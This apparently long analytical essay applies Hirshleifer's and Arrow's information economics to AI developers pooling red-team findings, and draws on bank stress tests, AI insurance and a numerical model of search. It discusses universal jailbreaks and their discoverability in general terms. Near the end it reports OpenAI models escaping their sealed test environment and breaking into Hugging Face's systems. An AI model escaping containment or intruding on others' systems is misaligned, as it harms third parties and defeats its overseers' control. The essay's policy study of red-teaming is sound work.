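# Hirshleifer's paradox of information and the sharing of red-team findings among AI developers

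## Red-team findings and Hirshleifer's argument about information

Hirshleifer's paradox of information is the economic result that a piece of information can be worth a great deal to the person who holds it and nothing to society. Jack Hirshleifer derived it from an example about corn in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). He also showed that a community can lose when news reaches everyone early, because it may arrive before people have insured one another against what it reveals. Since 2025, several companies that build advanced AI models have told one another what they learn about how their models can cause harm, and Hirshleifer's argument raises the question of what that information is worth, and to whom. Kenneth Arrow's earlier argument about inventions, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), raises the more practical worry that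 a company that receives its rivals' results for free may put less effort into getting its own.

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a model to find out how someone could make it cause harm. Red-teamers may work for the developer, an outside testing group or a government institute. They spend much of their time on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Those safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests and adding classifiers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes classifiers as AI systems that accompany the main model and block dangerous uses. Some jailbreaks unlock a single forbidden answer, but a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so whoever has it can ask one question after another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*,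 report that researchers have found universal jailbreaks in even the most advanced models, and that a company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it.

Other tests, called dangerous-capability tests, check what a model could do without its safeguards, such as whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that these tests are meant to show whether a model has reached a threshold at which it needs further safeguards. A finding is a jailbreak or dangerous capability that red-teaming has uncovered, and a developer's search effort is the money, staff and computing it devotes to looking for findings.

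A pool is an arrangement for developers to share their findings with one another. The best-known one dates from March 2025, when the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model, and what the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* calls "capabilities of concern". By February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged whole repositories of jailbreaks. Outside such arrangements, each company mostly learns alone. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes attack patterns and failure modes as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all".

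A red-team finding is a public good in the sense that one developer can use it without leaving less for others. If a developer trains its classifier on a newly found jailbreak, a rival can train on the same jailbreak the next day. Economists usually also require that nobody can be excluded from a public good, and findings meet this condition only in part. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, for example, limited sharing to member firms. A finding's value to a second developer also depends on its transferability, the chance that a finding made on one model helps to protect another.

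### Arrow's reason for expecting too little search

Arrow asked whether competitive markets invest the right amount in invention, which he defined broadly as the production of knowledge. Red-teaming fits that definition well enough. He expected markets to invest too little, partly because the work is risky. A red team can search for a month and find nothing, and the company cannot easily insure itself against that outcome, because a payment for failure would weaken the motive to succeed. Arrow compared this to fire insurance, which makes people less careful about fires.

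Ownership is a harder problem. Information may cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy, so the first buyer can undercut the seller. Using the information tends to reveal it, and employees who change jobs take it with them. Information is also hard to sell because buyers do not know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have it for free. Economists still name this problem after Arrow. A developer that tried to sell a jailbreak to a rival would face it, because any description detailed enough to prove that the jailbreak works would more or less give the rival the jailbreak.

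Arrow's remaining reason was that knowledge has increasing returns in use. A search costs the same whether its result protects one model or twenty. Suppose a search costs $2 million and its finding would spare each of five developers a $1 million loss. The search would save them $5 million in total, but no single developer will pay for it, because each counts only the $1 million it would save itself.

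Arrow drew a dilemma from this that applies to every pool. Since copying costs almost nothing, everybody who can use an existing finding ought to have it free. But free distribution, he wrote, "provides no incentive for investment in research". A firm that can keep its result to itself has a reason to invest, but others who could use the result go without it. He thought underinvestment would be worst in basic research, which is used mainly for further research, and concluded that government or another body not guided by profit and loss would have to pay for part of it.

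The dilemma is milder for red-teaming than for pure science in one respect, because a developer has its own model to protect and would do some searching even if it gave every result away. It is worse in another respect, because much of the damage from a misused model falls on third parties, so a developer that considers only its own losses undervalues findings even when no one shares them. Sharing adds the problem of free-riding, in which developers search less because they expect to receive others' findings for free.

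### Hirshleifer's corn

Hirshleifer agreed that inventors rarely capture the full benefit of what they learn, but he argued that economists had overlooked an opposing force. Whoever learns something first can profit from other people's ignorance, even when the knowledge has no other use.

Hirshleifer began by separating foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is knowing early what everyone will eventually learn anyway, such as next year's weather. Discovery is recognizing something that already exists but stays hidden unless someone looks for it. His examples include the properties of materials and the millionth digit of pi. He worked out foreknowledge in detail because it is simpler.

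Everyone in his example is alike. Each person has 100 units of corn now. Later each will have 200 units if the world turns out to be in state a, and 80 units if it turns out to be in state b. They all give state a a probability of 0.6. Nobody can plant or store corn, but people can trade claims on it, and a claim on a-corn delivers one unit in state a and nothing in state b. Hirshleifer measured the satisfaction from an amount of corn by its natural logarithm, which climbs more and more slowly as the amount grows. People with such preferences are risk-averse: losing 50 units hurts them more than gaining 50 pleases them. Their expected utility, the average satisfaction they can look forward to, is

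ln(corn now) + 0.6 × ln(corn in state a) + 0.4 × ln(corn in state b),

which comes to 4.6052 + 3.1790 + 1.7528 = 9.5370.

Since everyone holds the same things, prices settle where nobody wishes to trade. Measured in present corn, a claim on one unit of a-corn costs 0.6 × 100/200 = 0.3, and a claim on one unit of b-corn costs 0.4 × 100/80 = 0.5. The b-corn claim costs more, although state b is less likely, because corn will be scarce in that state. At these prices each person's holdings are worth 100 + 60 + 40 = 200 units of present corn.

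Now suppose one person learns privately, and for certain, which state is coming. If it is state a, that person's claims on b-corn are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so the claims still sell for 40 units. Those 40 units buy 133.3 more units of a-corn, and the person eats 333.3 units later instead of 200. If it is state b, the claims on a-corn sell for 60 units, which buy 120 more units of b-corn, and the person eats 200 units later instead of 80. Weighted by the chances of each piece of news, expected utility rises to 10.2100. At the ruling prices, a person would give up about 57 of their 200 units of wealth to be the only one told.

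A bolder person can do better by speculating. On learning that state a is coming, the speculator spends all 200 units of wealth on a-corn, buying 666.7 units at a price of 0.3, and then tells everybody. The price jumps to 0.5, which makes the holding worth 333.3, and the speculator sells part of it to eat more now. The same strategy works for state b, and expected utility reaches 10.8830. Hirshleifer noted that selling the news itself might be even more profitable, but the seller would have to prove that they had it, since anyone can claim to know the future.

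Hirshleifer then concluded that the community as a whole should pay an outsider nothing to tell everyone at once which state is coming. If everyone learns that it is state a, everyone wants to sell b-corn and no one wants to buy it. The price of b-corn drops to zero, the price of a-corn goes to 0.5, and each person eats exactly what they would have eaten without the information.

| Who learns the state in advance | Corn now and later, state a | Corn now and later, state b | Expected utility |
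|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 |
| One person, who rearranges what he or she will eat | 100, 333.3 | 100, 200 | 10.2100 |
| One person, who speculates and then publicizes | 166.7, 333.3 | 250, 200 | 10.8830 |
| Everyone | 100, 200 | 100, 80 | 9.5370 |

The news is therefore worth a lot to its holder (its private value) but nothing to everyone together (its social value). It produces no extra corn, so the informed person gains only what the people who traded with him lose. If everyone spent 50 units trying to get the news first, each would be acting sensibly, but together they would waste a quarter of their wealth. Hirshleifer compared this to mining gold for use as money, where more metal only raises the price level.

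Something similar could happen among AI developers. A developer that knows of a jailbreak that works on its rivals' models but not its own can use that knowledge to win cautious customers. It gains these customers at its rivals' expense by keeping the finding to itself, and searching for jailbreaks only for this purpose would be as wasteful as racing to learn the weather.

### When people would pay for silence

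When everyone has identical holdings, an announcement moves prices but makes no one better or worse off. Hirshleifer then let holdings differ and found that risk-averse people would pay the outsider to say nothing until they had finished trading.

His article has no figures for this case, but the corn example can be adapted to provide them. Suppose half the people own land that does well in state a, so that each has 100 units of corn now, 300 in state a and 20 in state b. Each person in the other half has 100 now, 100 in state a and 140 in state b. The averages are the same as before, so the prices are still 0.3 and 0.5, and everybody's holdings are still worth 200. While the state is unknown, each person in the first half sells 100 units of a-corn for 30 and spends the 30 on 60 units of b-corn from the others. The two halves thereby insure each other, and everyone will have 200 in state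 a and 80 in state b, with the same expected utility as before, 9.5370.

Suppose instead that the outsider announces the state before they trade. If it is state a, the owners of b-land hold claims that nobody will buy. They end up with 75 units now and 150 later, while the owners of a-land get 125 and 250. If it is state b, the owners of a-land get 62.5 and 50, and the owners of b-land get 137.5 and 110. Calculated before the announcement, expected utility is 9.4287 for the owners of a-land and 9.4465 for the owners of b-land. Both groups are worse off, although there is just as much corn. At the old prices, the loss is equivalent to 9 to 11 units of wealth out of 200, which is roughly what each person would pay to prevent the announcement.

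Economists call this loss the Hirshleifer effect. Welfare falls when information becomes public before people have insured one another against what it reveals. The loss doesn't occur if the announcement comes after the trade, because everyone already holds the same 200 or 80, the price changes give nobody a reason to trade again, and expected utility stays at 9.5370. Hirshleifer thought this order was the more reasonable assumption, since trading goes on all the time. The effect can still be serious where people have had no chance to insure, and whether they have had that chance is a question for both banks and AI developers.

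### Information that people can act on

So far, people could only trade on the news. Hirshleifer next let each person make one small investment, giving up a unit of present corn to get 2.5 more units in either state a or state b, but not both. At the original prices, 2.5 units of a-corn are worth 0.75, less than the unit given up, and 2.5 units of b-corn are worth 1.25. So without the news, everyone invests for state b.

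If the whole community learns that state a is coming, everyone switches to investing for state a, and each person later has 202.5 units instead of 200. Public information now has social value, though private information still does not. A single person who knows that state a is coming will keep investing for state b, because b-corn still sells for 1.25 while other traders don't know this, and will sell the worthless claims along with the rest. The informed person makes a large profit even though the investment stays in the wrong place.

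In Hirshleifer's example, telling everyone raises each person's expected utility by about 0.007, while being the only one told raises it by about 0.67, roughly ninety times as much. The exact ratio means little because it depends on how small he made the investment. If early warning let people save half the harvest, telling everyone would be worth far more. Red-teaming differs most from the corn example in this respect, because a developer that learns of a flaw can repair it, and repair is the main reason to look for flaws.

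He also saw that speculators have a strong motive to publicize what they know, because a speculator who has bought at the old prices profits only when others learn the truth. In an earlier draft, *Notes on the Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1967), he suggested that private effort tends to produce too much information but to spread too little of it. He thought this supported patents, which reward inventors on condition that they publish, and added that subsidizing industrial espionage might be wise. A pool of red-team findings is another way to spread what its members already know. Developers, however, have no obvious counterpart to the speculator's motive. A company seldom profits when the world learns of a flaw in its own model, and it may bear a disclosure penalty, the harm a developer suffers because a finding about its model became known.

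Disagreement can also lead to excessive spending. Hirshleifer imagined a horse race that costs $100 to run and shows breeders which horse is fastest, knowledge worth $5 to society. An owner who is sure his horse will win expects to make $90 in bets, which is not enough to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each sure of a different horse, will pay for it together. Similarly, developers might fund a public contest together if each expects its own model to come out safest.

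Hirshleifer argued that the analysis is similar for discovery, with one change. His example was an alloy with an extremely high melting point that would make nuclear fusion power cheap. Such an alloy may be possible, but it will never come to light on its own, so an investor must consider the chance that it is possible *and* that somebody succeeds in making it in time, which is smaller than the chance that it is possible at all. Whoever makes it can profit both from the invention and from trading ahead of the price changes it will cause. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years in fruitless lawsuits to defend the patent, could in principle have bought cotton land instead.

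For discovery, Hirshleifer overturned the presumption that people search too little, but he did not conclude that they always search too much. He wrote that the profit from trading ahead may be larger or smaller than the benefit the inventor fails to capture, with no necessary link between the two. In practice, an inventor has limited money to bet, and many other things also move the price of cotton. Some readers have stated his claim more strongly than he did. *Hirshleifer on the Private and Social Value of Information*, a commentary on the article, says he showed that the private incentive to discover technological information always exceeds its social value. He wrote only that it "may quite possibly" do so.

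### Three claims about a pool

People who cite Hirshleifer on information sharing may mean any of three claims, which have different consequences for a pool.

One of Hirshleifer's arguments is that early disclosure destroys insurance. This happens only when people face different risks, can insure against them, and hear the news before they have done so. It does not depend on how hard anyone searches for information. Where those conditions hold, the remedy is to arrange the insurance first or to delay the news.

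Private search can also be excessive, because part of the searcher's gain is someone else's loss. This is Hirshleifer's main result. A pool that requires its members to share findings promptly removes the searcher's head start, and with it the motive to search for gains at others' expense. Members would do less of this searching, and society would save the resources it uses.

The remaining claim is that unpaid sharing leads to too little search, because each member waits for the others and flaws that somebody would otherwise have repaired go unfound. This is the usual worry about pools, and it comes from Arrow. Hirshleifer mentioned underinvestment mainly to argue that overinvestment can also occur.

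The wasteful-search and free-riding accounts are easy to confuse because both predict that developers will spend less on red-teaming after joining a pool. A fall in spending therefore doesn't prove that the pool has done harm. That depends on whether the abandoned search would have led to repairs that now come late or not at all, or would only have duplicated findings that a rival already had. For jailbreaks, I would side with Arrow by default, except that duplication is plainly common when several companies test similar models against similar tricks. Which effect is larger depends on numbers that a model of the game between developers can make explicit.

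### Is a jailbreak foreknowledge or discovery?

Strictly speaking, a jailbreak is a discovery, because it is a hidden property of a model that, unlike tomorrow's weather, does not become known just by waiting. But attackers are looking for jailbreaks too. If they are sure to find a given one within the month, a developer that finds it today gains at most a month's warning, so the finding is effectively foreknowledge. The developer needs coverage, which is the probability that it learns of a flaw before an attacker uses it.

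Many jailbreaks are like this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Research by one of the two found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Keeping such a finding out of a pool would do little to keep it from attackers, and would leave the other developers without the warning.

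Other jailbreaks take far more work to find. At the end of 2025, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that in testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, though testers eventually jailbroke every system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that costs varied more than a hundredfold among four leading models, and that on two of them testers found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000. The harder a flaw is to find, the more likely it would have stayed hidden until the developer replaced the model, and the more the finding resembles Hirshleifer's example of the alloy.

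Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks grades "discoverability", or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, as one of its four measures. A jailbreak that is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be, gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. If somebody posts a technique online, its score can rise without any change in the model.

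That possibility makes this case different from the corn example, because publishing an unrepaired jailbreak makes an attack more likely, while announcing the weather does not change it. Hirshleifer treated information as either private, known to one person, or public, known to everyone, and set aside the cases in between. A pool is one of those cases, meant to give a finding to every developer that can repair the flaw and keep it from everyone who would exploit it. For an easy jailbreak, speed matters a great deal and secrecy hardly matters. For a hard one, a leak from the pool could give attackers something they would never have found, so each additional member adds some risk as well as protection.

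When a model goes on sale, knowledge of its dangerous capabilities shifts from discovery toward foreknowledge. Before release, only the developer and its chosen testers can find these capabilities. Afterwards, thousands of users try things out, and the capabilities will gradually become known whether or not the developer has looked for them. A warning is most useful in the weeks before release, which is also when a developer has most reason to keep it from competitors. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, included the concern that sharing results before release could alert rivals to a coming product and lead them to rush out their own.

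## When disclosure destroys insurance: bank stress tests and cover for AI losses

Economists have studied the Hirshleifer effect most closely in banking, where supervisors test firms for weaknesses and then have to decide whom to tell. Their stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a deep recession. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) describes the 2013 round, in which the US Federal Reserve assumed that output fell by nearly 5 percent, unemployment rose to 12 percent and share prices dropped by more than half. A bank failed the test if its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would fall below a set level. The Fed then expected the bank to limit payouts to shareholders or raise more capital.

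Supervisors traditionally kept the results of bank examinations confidential. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd–Frank Act required the Fed to publish the results of its stress tests, and in 2013 the Fed named each of the 18 banks and gave its figures. Economists have argued since then about whether the Fed should disclose these results.

### How banks insure one another

Banks make long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time. If many depositors withdraw at once, even a sound bank may run out of cash. In a well-known model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale, banks guard against this by holding deposits in one another. A bank facing heavy withdrawals draws on its deposits at other banks, which can pay as long as their own depositors are not also withdrawing heavily. This lets every bank hold less idle cash. The banks agree to the arrangement because none of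 them knows in advance which will need help.

Suppose the supervisor announces that a particular bank will not survive the next shock. Any bank that then promised it cash would almost certainly have to pay, so none will promise. The weak bank is like the landowners in Hirshleifer's corn example whose claims nobody would buy. The prospect of such an announcement makes every bank worse off before the test, because any of them might turn out to be the weak one.

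A bank that loses business because of a bad result suffers a different kind of harm. Goldstein and Sapra set this harm aside because the bank's competitors mostly gain what it loses, so a supervisor who cares about everyone has little reason to prevent it. Much of the penalty that an AI developer fears from disclosure is of this kind. If customers leave for a rival after hearing about a jailbreak, the developer has a reason to keep quiet, but the disclosure hasn't destroyed any insurance.

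### How much a supervisor should reveal

In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) worked out the best disclosure policy for a supervisor who knows more than the market. In their model, a bank suffers an extra loss if the value of its assets falls below a critical level, perhaps because its depositors panic. The supervisor can forecast part of each bank's value, and the rest is luck. Banks can protect themselves by exchanging their uncertain assets for a fixed payment of at most the average value of the banks taking part.

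When that average is above the critical amount, every bank can be safe, and the supervisor should reveal nothing, because naming the weak banks would shut them out. When the average is below the critical amount, the exchange cannot start with every bank in it. The supervisor should then give a high score to all the strong banks and some of the weak ones, chosen so that the group's average just reaches the critical amount, and a low score to the rest. Publishing every bank's figure would still do harm by excluding weak banks that the strong ones could have supported.

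The answer changes if each bank already knows its own strength. Very strong banks will refuse to join a group with a mediocre average, so the supervisor has to reveal more to keep them in, sometimes even when the average is good. Under some further conditions, full disclosure is best. This case is closer to AI, because a developer knows its own red-team results. Goldstein and Leitner add that a strong firm, left to itself, will publish good results without regard to the weak firms it exposes. If developers insured one another, a developer that advertised how well its model resisted attack would be doing much the same.

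Goldstein and Sapra nevertheless think that publishing stress-test results does more good than harm. Investors who can see a bank's risks will charge it more to borrow, which discourages recklessness. Their example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when accounting rules let lenders carry mortgages at their original values long after interest rates had made them worth less. Earlier disclosure would arguably have made the clean-up cheaper. Publication also disciplines the supervisor. In 2009 the Fed said beforehand what a bank needed to pass and what would happen if it failed, and people believed the results, whereas few believed those of the first European tests in 2010.

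They recommend publishing totals for the banking system where that is enough, and otherwise grouping banks of different strengths together. If a supervisor must publish bad news about one bank, it should announce a credible remedy at the same time. The obvious remedy for a red-team finding is to fix the flaw.

Publication can also change how hard others look for information. Goldstein and Sapra warn that traders may do less research when the government publishes what they would have looked for, which is similar to the worry about free-riding in pools. Goldstein and Leitner cite a model by Andolfatto, Berentsen and Waller in which reducing this effort is the only reason to disclose. The information in that model has no social value, and the authorities should publish it only if people would otherwise waste money finding it out for themselves.

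### Evidence from the laboratory and from banks

The effect is hard to measure in real banks because governments usually take other measures when they publish bad news. Goldstein and Leitner note that the American tests of 2009 came with a promise of government capital for banks that could not raise it privately. If markets calmed down afterwards, the promise may have been the reason. *The dark side of stress tests* combines a model of trading between banks with data from the 2011 and 2014 tests, and concludes that disclosure lowers expected risk-adjusted profits for a sizable minority of banks, especially the systemically important ones. That fits the theory, although lower profits can have causes other than lost insurance.

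Cox, Davis and colleagues (2023) studied the question in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. They knew of no earlier experiment on the Hirshleifer effect. The 153 participants were students at Virginia Commonwealth University. In most sessions, one student played a bank and three played buyers. The bank owned an asset with a basic value of $6, $9 or $13 in laboratory money, each equally likely, plus a random amount between −$5 and $5. It could sell the asset or keep it, and it earned a $15 bonus if it ended up with at least $10.

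The three values average $9.33, so a buyer who knows nothing about the asset will not pay the $10 that the bank needs. If the buyer learns only that the asset is not the $6 one, it is worth $11 on average, and a bank with a $9 asset can sell it and be safe. If the buyer learns the exact value, only a bank with the $13 asset can sell it for the $10 it needs. Each student played 15 rounds under each of the three rules. The theory predicted that banks would earn the bonus 43 percent of the time with no disclosure, 70 percent with partial disclosure and 50 percent with full disclosure.

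With human buyers, the differences between the rules were not statistically significant. The buyers paid too much, often more than the asset was worth on average, and so they rescued banks that the theory expected to fail. Cox and colleagues also ran sessions in which a computer bid exactly the expected value:

| What buyers learn | Predicted share of rounds with a bonus | Computer buyers | Human buyers |
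|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 33–36% | 69% |
| Whether the asset is the worst kind | 70% | 58–62% | 57–64% |
| The exact basic value | 50% | 34–44% | 62–63% |

*The ranges cover banks that knew their own asset's basic value and banks that did not.*

With computer buyers, banks did 14 to 28 percentage points worse under full disclosure than under partial disclosure. This drop, the Hirshleifer effect, appeared even though the students playing banks made many mistakes, refusing nearly half of the offers they should have accepted when their asset was worth more than $10. But only 29 students took part in those sessions, and the computer buyers guaranteed a market that priced risk correctly. The experiment is decent evidence that too much disclosure can destroy insurance where insurance works. Banks in the experiment also did as badly with no disclosure as with full disclosure, or worse,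 which matters for AI because the insurance market for AI losses works poorly.

### Four firms and one loss

A smaller example makes it easier to see what a repair changes. Four firms each hold 100. One of them has a flaw that will cost it 80, but nobody knows which firm. As in the corn example, each firm's utility is the logarithm of what it ends up with. If the four agree to share the loss, each pays 20 and keeps 80 for certain.

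If someone names the victim before they agree, the other three have no reason to sign. Seen from beforehand, each firm then has three chances in four of keeping 100 and one chance in four of keeping 20. The certain amount that would be just as good is

100^(3/4) × 20^(1/4) = 66.9.

Each firm would therefore pay up to 80 − 66.9 = 13.1 to keep the name secret until they had signed. The total loss is 80 either way, and the whole 13.1 comes from having to bear the risk alone.

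If the named firm can repair the flaw for 10, it keeps 90. The prospect is then worth 100^(3/4) × 90^(1/4) = 97.4, far more than the 80 from silence and insurance.

| What happens | The three lucky firms keep | The unlucky firm keeps | Worth to each firm beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| They insure, and nobody learns the name in time | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Someone names the victim first; no repair is possible | 100 | 20 | 66.9 |
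| Someone names the victim first; it repairs the flaw for 10 | 100 | 90 | 97.4 |
| They insure, then learn the name and share the cost of repair | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Disclosure is better than silence as long as the repair costs less than about 59. If the firm spends 10 on a repair that may fail, disclosure is still better when the repair works more than about 64 percent of the time. These thresholds count only the firms' own losses. If the flaw would also hurt outsiders, an even more expensive or less reliable repair is worth making.

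If the repair costs between 59 and 80, the firms would rather not learn which of them is affected before they have insured. A repair at 70, for example, saves 10 overall, but the unlucky firm would have to pay the 70 alone. Insuring first avoids this problem. It is the best order at any repair cost below 80, but when the repair costs 10 it improves on prompt disclosure by only 0.1 per firm, which would not justify delaying a warning while lawyers draft an insurance contract.

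### Do AI developers have insurance to lose?

AI developers buy some liability insurance, but very little compared with what they might have to pay. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that OpenAI was covered for up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, against claims in the billions. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. According to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, the company said that no single insurer may have the capacity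 to cover one.

The four-firm example gives a rough idea of how much such thin cover matters. Suppose the firms can insure only a tenth of the loss, with each paying 2 into a fund that gives the victim 8. Each firm's prospect is then worth 70.3, and naming the victim first costs each firm the equivalent of 3.5 instead of 13.1.

Companies that use AI are losing cover too. Most of their existing policies were written before generative AI spread and do not mention it, so people generally assume they cover it. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and reports that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) found growing interest in three standard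 exclusions that insurers can add to commercial liability policies. Insurers do not have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own.

Some specialists have moved the other way. Armilla offers cover of up to $25 million per customer for AI that underperforms or invents facts, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Test results affect this kind of cover. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it, and it insures a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Underwriters at Beazley ask about AI governance before providing cover.

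A customer of these insurers could lose its policy because of a bad finding, or pay more at the next renewal. That would be a Hirshleifer effect on a small scale. But the specialists mostly insure particular uses of AI, and CSIS gives no case in which a jailbreak changed what a frontier developer pays for insurance. Insurers can hardly judge frontier models. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that restricted releases and worn-out public benchmarks leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

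The AI insurance market therefore resembles the bad times in Goldstein and Leitner's model, when a market cannot start without some disclosure, though the reason is partly different. In their simplest case, everybody knows the banking system is weak, whereas AI insurers cannot tell careful customers from careless ones and fear attracting the careless. More information about how models fail would probably create more insurance than it destroyed. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents for this purpose, along with independent organizations to verify developers' safety claims.

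The other obstacle, which better information would not remove, is that losses may arrive together. Thousands of companies run the same few models, so one defect could hurt all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon calls this "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Developers who tried to insure one another would face the same problem. If one jailbreak costs each of the four firms in the example 80 on the same day, every firm is left with 20, and no agreement among them can help.

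Highly transferable jailbreaks are the most useful findings to share, but developers could least insure each other against them because they threaten every developer. Developers could insure each other against flaws specific to one model, but hearing about those flaws does little to help the others. This limits how often sharing findings could destroy insurance between developers.

### Mutual insurance and promises of help

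Developers could still form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes one for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. Members would have a reason to care how well the others test their models, because their own money would be at stake.

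Such a mutual would also give developers cover that sharing findings could put at risk. The developers in the pool would be insuring one another, so keeping findings secret from outsiders would not protect anyone's cover. A developer that learned through the pool that a rival's model had many vulnerabilities might refuse to renew on equal terms. The members could avoid most of this problem by fixing several years' contributions before they exchanged findings. They could also share an attack technique without saying whose model it broke, since other developers need the technique to test their own models but can usually do without the name. A bank supervisor cannot withhold names so easily, because most of the information in a stress test result lies in which bank it describes.

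Developers can share risk without an insurance policy. They might promise, before anyone knows who will need help, to lend engineers or computing power to whichever of them suffers a serious attack. Revealing the likely victim would weaken that promise, just as it weakens promises between banks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports the nearest thing to such an agreement, joint safety work by the three leading developers, but that work is meant to prevent accidents rather than share the losses.

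An incident in July 2026 suggests how little had been promised in advance. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS reports that Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing to strengthen the community's defenses. The two companies had no contract, and by early September OpenAI had not agreed.

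Large developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company they own, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. Unless the captive passes some of the risk to outside insurers, it only moves money within the company. Shareholders are better placed, because an investor who owns shares in several AI companies already has some protection against trouble at any one of them, and later news does not remove that protection. Hirshleifer thought this case, in which people have traded before the announcement, was more typical.

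Developers protect some customers by contract. CSIS notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and others promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, while OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability for most other harms at the previous twelve months' fees. A jailbreak finding could lead a developer to offer narrower terms in later contracts, but it would not cancel a promise already in force, and it would give the developer a chance to fix the model.

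Lost insurance is thus a weak objection to the pools that exist now, because developers have little mutual insurance to lose and can usually repair a jailbreak once they know about it. The objection would be stronger for a mutual insurer whose members had released open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If a red team found a dangerous capability in one of these models, the finding might have little use except to show the other members whose losses they were about to share. The members would therefore have good reason to settle the terms of their insurance before testing began.

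## A worked model of four developers, with and without a pool

If pools destroy little insurance, the main argument against them is that they may reduce developers' search for flaws. A small model helps to distinguish free-riding that leaves flaws unfound from a harmless reduction in duplicated work. All its numbers are invented for illustration, and the amounts can be read as millions of dollars.

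Each of N developers has a model with one hidden flaw. If an attacker uses the flaw before the developer learns of it, the developer loses L. To prevent this, it can buy an amount of search x at a cost of c per unit. Its coverage is then

1 − e^(−x),

which means that one unit of search gives coverage of 63 percent and a second unit catches 63 percent of what the first would have missed. Each further unit therefore helps less than the one before. A developer that learns of its flaw repairs it at once, at no cost.

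### Why pooled developers search less and stay equally safe

A developer on its own pays c·x for search and expects to lose L·e^(−x) to attackers. A little more search costs c per unit and reduces the expected loss at the rate L·e^(−x). The developer keeps buying until the two are equal:

c = L·e^(−x), so x = ln(L/c).

The chance of missing the flaw is then c/L. With L = 100 and c = 10, each developer buys 2.303 units of search for 23.03, has 90 percent coverage, and faces an expected loss of 10. The total cost of search and expected losses for four such developers is 4 × 33.03 = 132.1.

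Now suppose they form a pool and share everything they find. With transferability t, a unit of search by a rival is worth t units of a developer's own. If t is 0, the rival's findings are useless to it, and if t is 1, they are as good as its own. (Tests of four leading models in 2026 give some idea of the real figure.) A developer that buys x while each of the others buys y has coverage of

1 − e^(−(x + t(N−1)y)).

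It still pays only for its own search, and it still stops when another unit would save it less than c. So its effective search, its own plus what it gets from the others, comes to ln(L/c), exactly as before. Since the developers are alike, x equals y, and each buys

x = ln(L/c) / (1 + t(N−1)).

With full transfer, each of the four developers buys 0.58 units of search, a quarter of what it bought alone. Total spending on search drops from 92.1 to 23.0. Expected losses stay at 40, so the total cost falls to 63.0. Coverage stays at 90 percent, so the smaller red-teaming budgets don't make any model less safe.

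The developers could still do better, because each counts only the benefit to its own model. If they chose their total search X together, they would minimize cX + 4L·e^(−X), which gives X = ln(4L/c) = 3.69. Coverage would be 97.5 percent and the total cost 46.9. Free-riding therefore adds 63.0 − 46.9 = 16.1 to the total cost, while pooling saves 69.1. An agreement that each member buy 0.92 units would eliminate this extra cost, if the members could check that everyone kept to it.

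| Transferability | Search by each developer | Coverage in the pool | Total cost in the pool | Best possible coverage | Lowest possible total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as no pool) | 2.30 | 90% | 132.1 | 90% | 132.1 |
| 0.25 | 1.32 | 90% | 92.6 | 94.3% | 88.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 90% | 76.8 | 96% | 67.5 |
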